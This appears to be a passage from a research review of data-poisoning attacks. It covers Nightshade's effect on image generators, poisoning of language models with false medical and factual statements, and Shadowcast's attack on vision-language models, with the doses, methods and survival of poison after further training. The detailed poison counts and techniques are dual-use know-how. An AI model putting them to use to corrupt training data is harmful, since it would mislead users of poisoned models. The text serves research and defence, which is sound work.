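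A separately trained evaluator would still be better. Ding and colleagues used an ordinary image classifier in their ImageNet test and attribute the almost total failure of the poisoned classes partly to this stricter measure. But the update contained no correctly labeled pictures of those classes, which could explain the failure equally well. Scoring the same images with CLIP, a separate classifier and human raters would show how much the results depend on the choice of evaluator.

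### Small training sets and intact poisons

The two largest tests that trained models from scratch used 1 million and about 500,000 image-text pairs. A commercial training set of 600 million pairs is 600 to 1,200 times as large. Wu and colleagues say that even their smallest model took more than ten days to train on one processor, so they trained only one. Shan and colleagues also cite the cost of full-scale training.

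Cost is a good reason not to train on 600 million pairs, but a weaker reason not to try 10 million. Shan and colleagues needed eight days on one processor to train on a million pairs, and their figures for the first Stable Diffusion imply a price of about $4 an hour. If training time grows in proportion to the data, 10 million pairs would cost about $7,700. Even one such run would have directly tested whether the number of poison samples needed keeps rising with the amount of clean data.

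The researchers' other reply is that developers often continue training an existing model, so small updates are realistic. Wu and colleagues name companies that do this, such as NovelAI and Scenario.gg. However, Duan and colleagues write that a modern generator is usually trained on large web collections, then fine-tuned on curated data, then trained on human preferences. The updates in the Chicago experiments consisted of randomly chosen web pairs plus poison. This resembles regularly adding freshly scraped pictures, so the experiments provide much less evidence about fine-tuning on a carefully selected set.

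In every test, the poison images reached the training program intact, but websites often resize or recompress pictures. This doesn't matter when the poison is a mismatched caption, though it could weaken poison that depends on changes to the picture itself. The published poison counts don't account for this possible loss.

An artist also has fewer suitable images to choose from than the experimenters had. For their attack, Wu and colleagues used only pictures that CLIP matched to a single concept with more than 99 percent confidence. Paintings with several figures and a busy background would rarely qualify.

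Some details of the setups are unclear, including the size of the Nightshade updates. Shan and colleagues report 100 poisons per concept in their tests of many simultaneous attacks, but Ding and colleagues say that work used 40 per concept in a set of 50,000. These discrepancies change the poisoned share of the training data by a factor of two or more. They don't overturn the finding that the attacks worked, but anyone repeating the experiments would need to know which numbers are right.

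The two papers also give different sizes for LAION-Aesthetic, 600 million pairs in one and 120 million in the other. Both could be correct, because LAION has released versions with different quality cutoffs. If concepts are equally frequent in the smaller version, a model trained on it would have about 120,000 captions for "dog" instead of 600,000, and about 10,000 for "alien" instead of 52,000. The estimated number of poisons an attacker needs would also fall by a factor of five.

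### Replication outside Chicago

The Chicago group built Nightshade and promotes it to artists, so it has an interest in the tool's success. That is no reason to dismiss its results, and it has published several that are unwelcome to it. But studies by the same people can share unexamined choices. For example, Ding and colleagues took the learning rate for the poisoned models in the main tests from the Nightshade experiments. Research on language models found that the learning rate can change the number of poisons needed severalfold, so agreement between these studies doesn't show that the numbers would hold at another rate.

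The group's papers also conflict on whether feature-space poisons work on models other than the one they were made for. Shan and colleagues measured success in a test of four models, but Wu and colleagues, Shan among them, later expressed doubts. The measured success deserves more weight, since the doubts may concern models unlike those four. An independent test on current generators would settle the question.

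The Nightshade experiments never measured how well uniform pictures work without alteration, and Ding's paper partly fills that gap. Ding and colleagues paired captions about the poisoned concept, taken from real data, with unaltered pictures generated from prompts such as "a photo of" followed by the destination concept. These mismatched pairs damaged the poisoned concepts more than altered pictures did. So the alteration didn't add strength, as one would expect if uniform material makes the poison potent. The evidence is weak because general damage to the model may account for most of the difference.

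Results from two outside teams, Pan and colleagues and Jeong and Lee, support the idea that consistent pictures have extra influence, but neither team measured how many poisoned samples it takes to change what a model draws for a common word.

Two other teams compared their own attacks with Nightshade, but neither comparison counts as a successful or failed replication. Duan and colleagues tested Nightshade on easier goals, and the *Hydra* study doesn't state how many poison samples it used per concept.

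No outside team appears to have published an attempt, successful or not, to replicate the central result, that 50 to 200 altered images can spoil a common word. Practitioners don't seem to have tested it carefully either. Lack of access to the software doesn't explain this, since Ding's team worked from code that the Nightshade group had released, and Wu and colleagues put their own code online in May 2025.

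Outside researchers have mostly studied how to detect or remove the alterations, as Foerster and colleagues did with LightShed. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* shows that ordinary image-editing models threaten many protection tools. An alteration can be easy to remove and still be potent if nobody removes it, so these studies don't test how many poisoned images an attack needs. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* repeats the claim that tens of samples can significantly bias a model, but it cites Shan and colleagues for this, which makes the claim look better established without adding evidence.

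### Millions of downloads and no known damage

Nightshade was downloaded 250,000 times in its first five days and has spread widely since. In June 2025, the University of Cambridge (2025) put the combined downloads of Glaze and Nightshade at almost nine million. According to the University of Chicago Magazine, Glaze alone accounts for almost seven million. If the two figures date from about the same time, Nightshade accounts for roughly two million.

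Far fewer people probably use Nightshade regularly than have downloaded it, since some downloads will be updates or trials. Zakuga, an artist quoted in Scientific American, says that protecting a single image can take hours. It takes about a minute and a half on the researchers' hardware. Zakuga runs each picture through Nightshade and then through Glaze, as Zhao recommends. Glaze might weaken Nightshade's effect, and the published tests of potency used Nightshade alone.

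There appears to be no public report of Nightshade damaging a deployed model. In November 2026, the home page for Glaze and Nightshade listed new software versions and an award for Shan, but no affected model. Developers have said little. Microsoft's reply to Wu and colleagues was about the attack on its captioning service and doesn't show whether the company had looked for poison in its training data.

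The lack of reported damage is some evidence against the strongest reading of the Nightshade results, that about 100 images can spoil a word in any large model. Suppose one download in 100 had put a single poisoned picture into a developer's training set. That would be 20,000 pictures, or 100 for each of 200 popular words. If 100 were enough, many of those words would now produce obviously wrong images, and users would have noticed. Under the 2 percent rule, hardly any of those words would be affected, so the lack of reports fits the view that clean images dilute the poison.

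But it also fits many other explanations. The pictures may never have reached a training set, or developers may have filtered them out. Artists may have picked so many different destination concepts that the poisons worked against one another. A company that found a damaged model during testing could restore an earlier version without announcing it. Damage to a niche painter's style might also go unnoticed, because users would assume the model had never learned it.

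Nightshade could have effects other than harming a model. Zhao told Scientific American that it could push companies toward paying for images by making unlicensed data more expensive to clean. That cost wouldn't be visible in the generated images. Developers could reveal it by publishing what they spend on filtering, but none seems to have done so.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

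The main dispute is whether the number of poisons needed depends on the number of clean images of the concept, on the size of the whole training set or on neither. An outside team could test this by training the same model from scratch on 1 million, 10 million and 100 million pairs and attacking words of different semantic frequencies, say 0.01, 0.1 and 1 percent, at each size. This would separate the effect of the number of clean images from the effect of the size of the set.

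A word has 10,000 clean related images if it relates to 1 percent of the smallest set, 0.1 percent of the set of 10 million, or 0.01 percent of the set of 100 million. If only the number of clean related images protects a concept, words in all three cases should need about the same number of poison samples, around 200 under the 2 percent rule. If the total size of the set also matters, the word in the largest set should need more. If a fixed number of poison samples is enough for any word, similar numbers should work for words with 100 clean images and words with a million.

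One model can carry many attacks at once if the targeted words are far apart and the total number of poisoned pairs stays small. In the set of 1 million, testing three words at each combination of three frequencies and three doses (20, 100 and 400 poisons) would take 4,680 poisoned pairs. That is less than 0.5 percent of the data, and Shan and colleagues saw general quality decline at 1 percent. The larger sets would also need higher doses, but could easily include them without reaching that level.

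At the same price as before, one run at each size would cost about $85,000. Doing the two smaller runs three times each would raise the total to about $100,000 and show how much results vary by chance. The team should keep the learning rate and the number of passes through the data the same at every size, since either could change the results. It should also add the shuffled-caption control and uniform, unaltered pictures, and have people sort the generated images by whether they show the requested concept, the destination concept or neither. A second set of runs with machine-written captions would show whether the results hold for current training methods.

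Finding out whether real training sets contain enough poison requires a different and much cheaper study. A developer or an outside team could run a detector such as LightShed over a recent web crawl and count the Nightshade images for each concept. Even a very low false alarm rate would produce many wrong detections in a large crawl, so the team would have to check a sample of the flagged images by other means. Comparing each concept's count with its number of clean images would show whether any concept is near the dose that the experiments suggest is needed.

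## The same weakness in language and vision-language models

All the evidence so far concerns image generators, but the argument for concept sparsity doesn't depend on images. A language model trained on trillions of words may have learned the founding year of a small company from a few dozen sentences. Someone who wants to change its answer might only need to outweigh those sentences.

For the weakness to carry over to another kind of model, three conditions must hold:

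- Few training items support some unit of knowledge, such as a fact or a topic.
- An ordinary question calls on that unit, without a secret trigger.
- The poison competes only with clean items about the same unit, so the rest of the training set gives no protection.

Scarcity is easy to find in text. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, report that knowledge in web text follows a steep power law and that most of it appears rarely. But the attack must also work on an ordinary question, which rules out some well-known examples. The backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted rely on a trigger phrase that is very rare in clean text, and the attack on CLIP by Carlini and colleagues targeted one chosen picture rather than a concept.

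### Medical misinformation at 0.001 percent

In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper, Alber, Yang and colleagues studied false medical articles that contained no triggers. They planted the articles in a widely used training set, according to a US government summary, AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025).

Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* describes poisoning tests on the Pile, a training set that includes medical literature from PubMed. The team generated 150,000 false articles within 24 hours. In one test, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001 percent) with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation, and harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8 percent.

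The poison share makes this result look more surprising than it is, because it doesn't measure how much clean text concerned vaccines. The 60 medical topics in the study had an average of well over 200,000 mentions each, according to Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a repost of an Ars Technica report. That is close to the 240,000 captions that mention "fantasy" in LAION-Aesthetic. The effect was also modest. Just over 7 percent of answers contained wrong information when misinformation made up 0.001 percent of the data, and over 10 percent did at 0.01 percent, whereas an image generator poisoned with Nightshade fails most of the time. As with images, the poisoning also affected topics that weren't targeted, making the models less reliable on other medical questions.

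The team's institution, NYU Langone, says standard medical benchmarks didn't reveal the poisoned models. The team therefore proposed checking a model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of relations between terms such as drugs and diseases. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that this check caught 91.9 percent of harmful answers and had an F1 score, which combines that rate with precision, of 85.7 percent. These figures imply that about one in five flagged answers was harmless. The check doesn't change the model, and it can cover only knowledge in the graph, which is less likely to include obscure facts.

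### How much a false statement weighs

Two experiments give a rough idea of how false statements compete with true ones. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued training language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on statements about 52 subjects. One false statement was that hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck. The data contained only statements about these subjects, so the share of false statements was also the concept share.

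When 10 percent of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9 percent of the time. When 50 percent were false, they gave it 27 to 33 percent of the time. Typically, 25 to 35 percent of answers matched neither version. Among the remaining answers, the false one made up about 7 to 14 percent at the 10 percent level and 36 to 51 percent at the 50 percent level, which is close to the proportional baseline.

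Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained models on false capitals, such as Berlin for France. The training data for two small models contained 465 true statements about each country. When the researchers added 500 false statements per country (52 percent of the total), each model preferred the false capital in 18 of 33 cases. With 1,000 false statements (68 percent), both models always preferred it. These results are consistent with a model favoring whichever version it has seen more often.

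In these tests, a false statement counted about as much as a true one, whereas in the image model trained from scratch, each poisoned pair seemed to outweigh many clean ones. The variance argument may explain the difference. Both language teams wrote their true and false statements in the same styles or templates, so the false ones were no more uniform than the true ones.

Peng, Wu and Chen (2025), in *Swallowing the Poison Pills*, tested whether uniformity helps in text. They changed one detail in the same way throughout a set of documents, for example moving Nvidia's founding from 1993 to 1990. They expected this to work for much the same reason as in the variance argument for images. The uniform poison needed 13 to 20 percent fewer samples than less uniform alterations to do the same damage, a much smaller reduction than Nightshade achieved over mismatched pairs.

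The medical result also fits the idea that false text has little more influence than other text. If vaccines were mentioned about as often as the average topic, 2,000 false articles against 200,000 mentions should change about 1 percent of answers, or several percent if each article mentions vaccines repeatedly. The reported rise is roughly that size, although counting mentions is a crude measure.

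If false statements have no extra weight, an attacker needs about as many of them as there are true ones. That would take enormous effort for a topic like vaccines but very little for a fact that the training set states ten times.

### Rare facts and well-known ones

Peng and colleagues also tested whether rare facts are easier to corrupt. They paired ten well-known topics with ten obscure ones from the same fields, such as the chipmakers Nvidia and Lattice Semiconductor. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on altered documents about these topics. With 200 poisoned samples, the error rate on the altered details rose by 53.6 percentage points for obscure topics and 34.9 points for well-known ones. The gap remained when they mixed 49 or 99 samples of general Wikipedia text with each poisoned sample.

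Obscure topics needed about 40 percent fewer poisoned samples for the same damage. This matches the predicted direction, but the difference is small considering that Nvidia probably appears on the web far more than 40 percent more often than Lattice. One likely reason is that the team updated a finished model, so the new data didn't include the true statements from its original training. The team also judged fame by Google searches and Wikipedia page views, which only approximate how often a particular fact appears in training text.

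Churina and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Each fact received the same exposure, yet everyday facts shifted further toward the false answer than specialized or time-specific ones. The choice of false answers may explain part of this. "Tiger" is a plausible wrong answer to the question of which animal runs fastest, and a specialized question may not have an equally plausible one.

Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) suggest another possible reason in *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*. Their models retained new facts for tens of thousands of training steps when those facts conflicted with common knowledge, but lost unremarkable ones much sooner. A false claim about something well known conflicts with more of what the model has learned, so it may change the weights more.

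The results from Peng's and Churina's teams therefore don't settle the question, and both concern updates to models that had already been trained. The strongest prediction of concept sparsity is about training from scratch, where true and false statements compete in the same run. Testing that prediction would require counting how often the training text states each fact.

The same reasoning applies to whole languages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* suggests that attackers could more easily saturate a language that has little text on the web. But text in other languages might offer some protection. When Churina and colleagues poisoned models and then asked about the same facts in Russian, the models gave unclear answers more often and gave the false answer less consistently.

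Damage also spread between related topics, but mainly between famous ones. When Peng and colleagues attacked the topic of Nvidia, its error rate rose by about 42 points and that of its competitor AMD rose by about 15. Attacks on obscure topics raised error rates on related topics by less than 7.5 points, even when the target's own error rate rose by about 65. A rare fact may thus be easy to corrupt without much harm elsewhere.

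### Vision-language models that misread a picture

A vision-language model takes a picture and writes text about it, the reverse of what an image generator does. *Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao et al., 2024) made such a model describe pictures of Donald Trump as Joe Biden. Trump is the poisoned concept and Biden is the destination concept.

Each poison sample pairs a picture of Biden with accurate text about him. The attacker alters the picture slightly so that the model's image encoder represents it much like a picture of Trump. The pair looks correct to a person, but the model learns to write about Biden when it receives an encoding of Trump. Nightshade also hides a mismatch this way, but it alters a picture of the poisoned concept instead.

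Xu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on 3,500 clean pairs of pictures and detailed descriptions, plus up to 200 poisons. Thirty poisons gave a success rate above 60 percent. With 50 poisons, or 1.4 percent of the data, the attack succeeded more than 95 percent of the time for Trump. A second attack, which made the model mistake a check-engine light for a low-fuel light, succeeded more than 80 percent of the time. They counted a success only if the answer named the destination concept and left out the poisoned one, which is a stricter measure than Nightshade's.

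Two other attacks made the model describe junk food as healthy and video games as good for physical health. The clean model already gave the false description for about half of the video-game test pictures, so that result is less impressive. Scores on two general benchmarks hardly changed under any of the four attacks. Poisons made with a different model were weaker but generally still worked, and the attack remained effective in three of the four tasks after JPEG compression. The team left filters and other defenses to later work.

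Shadowcast meets the requirement that the attack work on an ordinary query, since "Who is this person?" is enough. It provides much weaker evidence on whether a few poisons can outweigh many clean pairs. A set of 3,500 general descriptions probably includes hardly any pictures of Trump or of dashboard lights, so the poisons made up nearly all the new data about those concepts. The experiment shows that a small update can overwrite what a model has learned, as it can in an image generator. To test competition with clean data, the team would have had to add clean pictures of Trump and measure how many more poisons the attack needed.

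The attack could also affect recaptioning. A poisoned captioner that called every statue a cat would mislabel even unaltered pictures. One successful attack on a widely used captioner could therefore produce far more false captions than an attacker could plant one at a time. Xu and colleagues didn't test this.

### Where facts differ from pictures

Text can contradict a false statement without discussing the fact directly, whereas a picture of a cat can't state that the cat is not a dog. For example, an article about Nvidia's thirtieth anniversary in 2023 implies that the company began in 1993, which contradicts a claim that it began in 1990. Counting only direct statements may therefore understate how well a famous fact is protected against poisoning.

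One result from Peng and colleagues fits this idea. When they added false documents about AMD to those about Nvidia, the damage to the model's knowledge of Nvidia was 26 percent greater than when they attacked Nvidia alone. Adding false documents about an unrelated subject, such as pandas, had much less effect. For obscure topics, also attacking related topics brought no such increase. Perhaps true knowledge of related companies helps a model resist false claims about Nvidia, and the combined attack weakens that knowledge.

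But a model can get a fact right in one use and wrong in another. Tian and Rizoiu tested this with a game in which a model answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is among four named cities. A fixed program then uses the answers to pick one of eight cities. They trained poisoned models on the true capitals until the models preferred the right answer in at least 96 percent of direct comparisons. In the game, these models led the program to the right city 10.8 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Models that had never been poisoned scored 88.4 percent after the same extra training.

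The loss was much smaller when the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones instead of replacing them, and 82.7 percent of choices were correct after the repair. The larger loss comes from three runs of one type of model, so its size is uncertain. Still, a developer who repairs "dog" in an image generator has a similar reason to test other prompts besides "a photo of a dog".

Further training without the false statements didn't help. Over 2,048 updates on data that omitted the affected countries, false answers rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on general clean data also did little to repair a poisoned image generator.

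The unit of knowledge is also harder to define in text. A developer can count captions that contain "dog", but people can state a fact in many ways, and one sentence can teach several facts. Tian and Rizoiu studied Facebook posts that claimed police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. In fact, 183 people faced some legal action, and police had charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. In a controlled version, the researchers changed the number and the wording separately. Posts about "arrests for arson" led the model to claim such arrests in 58 percent of answers, even when the posts gave the correct number, 24. Posts with the number 183 but accurate legal wording never did. Checking the model's answers only for the false number would therefore miss the false claim about arrests.

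After learning from web text, language models go through further training, including on instructions and human preferences. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) examines whether poison survives these stages. The poison survived when attackers controlled 0.1 percent of the pretraining data, according to *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025). That share is 100 times the one in the vaccine test, and some of the attacks used triggers, so the result provides little evidence about whether a rare fact altered by a few documents would stay altered. General instruction training may hardly mention such a fact, and so may do little to correct it.

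Poison can also enter at the later stages. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) reports that 100 training examples could override what a model had learned about the phrase "this talentless actor" and make it treat the phrase as praise. In some settings, larger models changed more quickly. For facts, however, Peng and colleagues found more damage in smaller models, so a larger model isn't reliably safer. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* notes that developers often check and curate the data for these later stages by hand, which makes that data harder for an outsider to poison than a web crawl.
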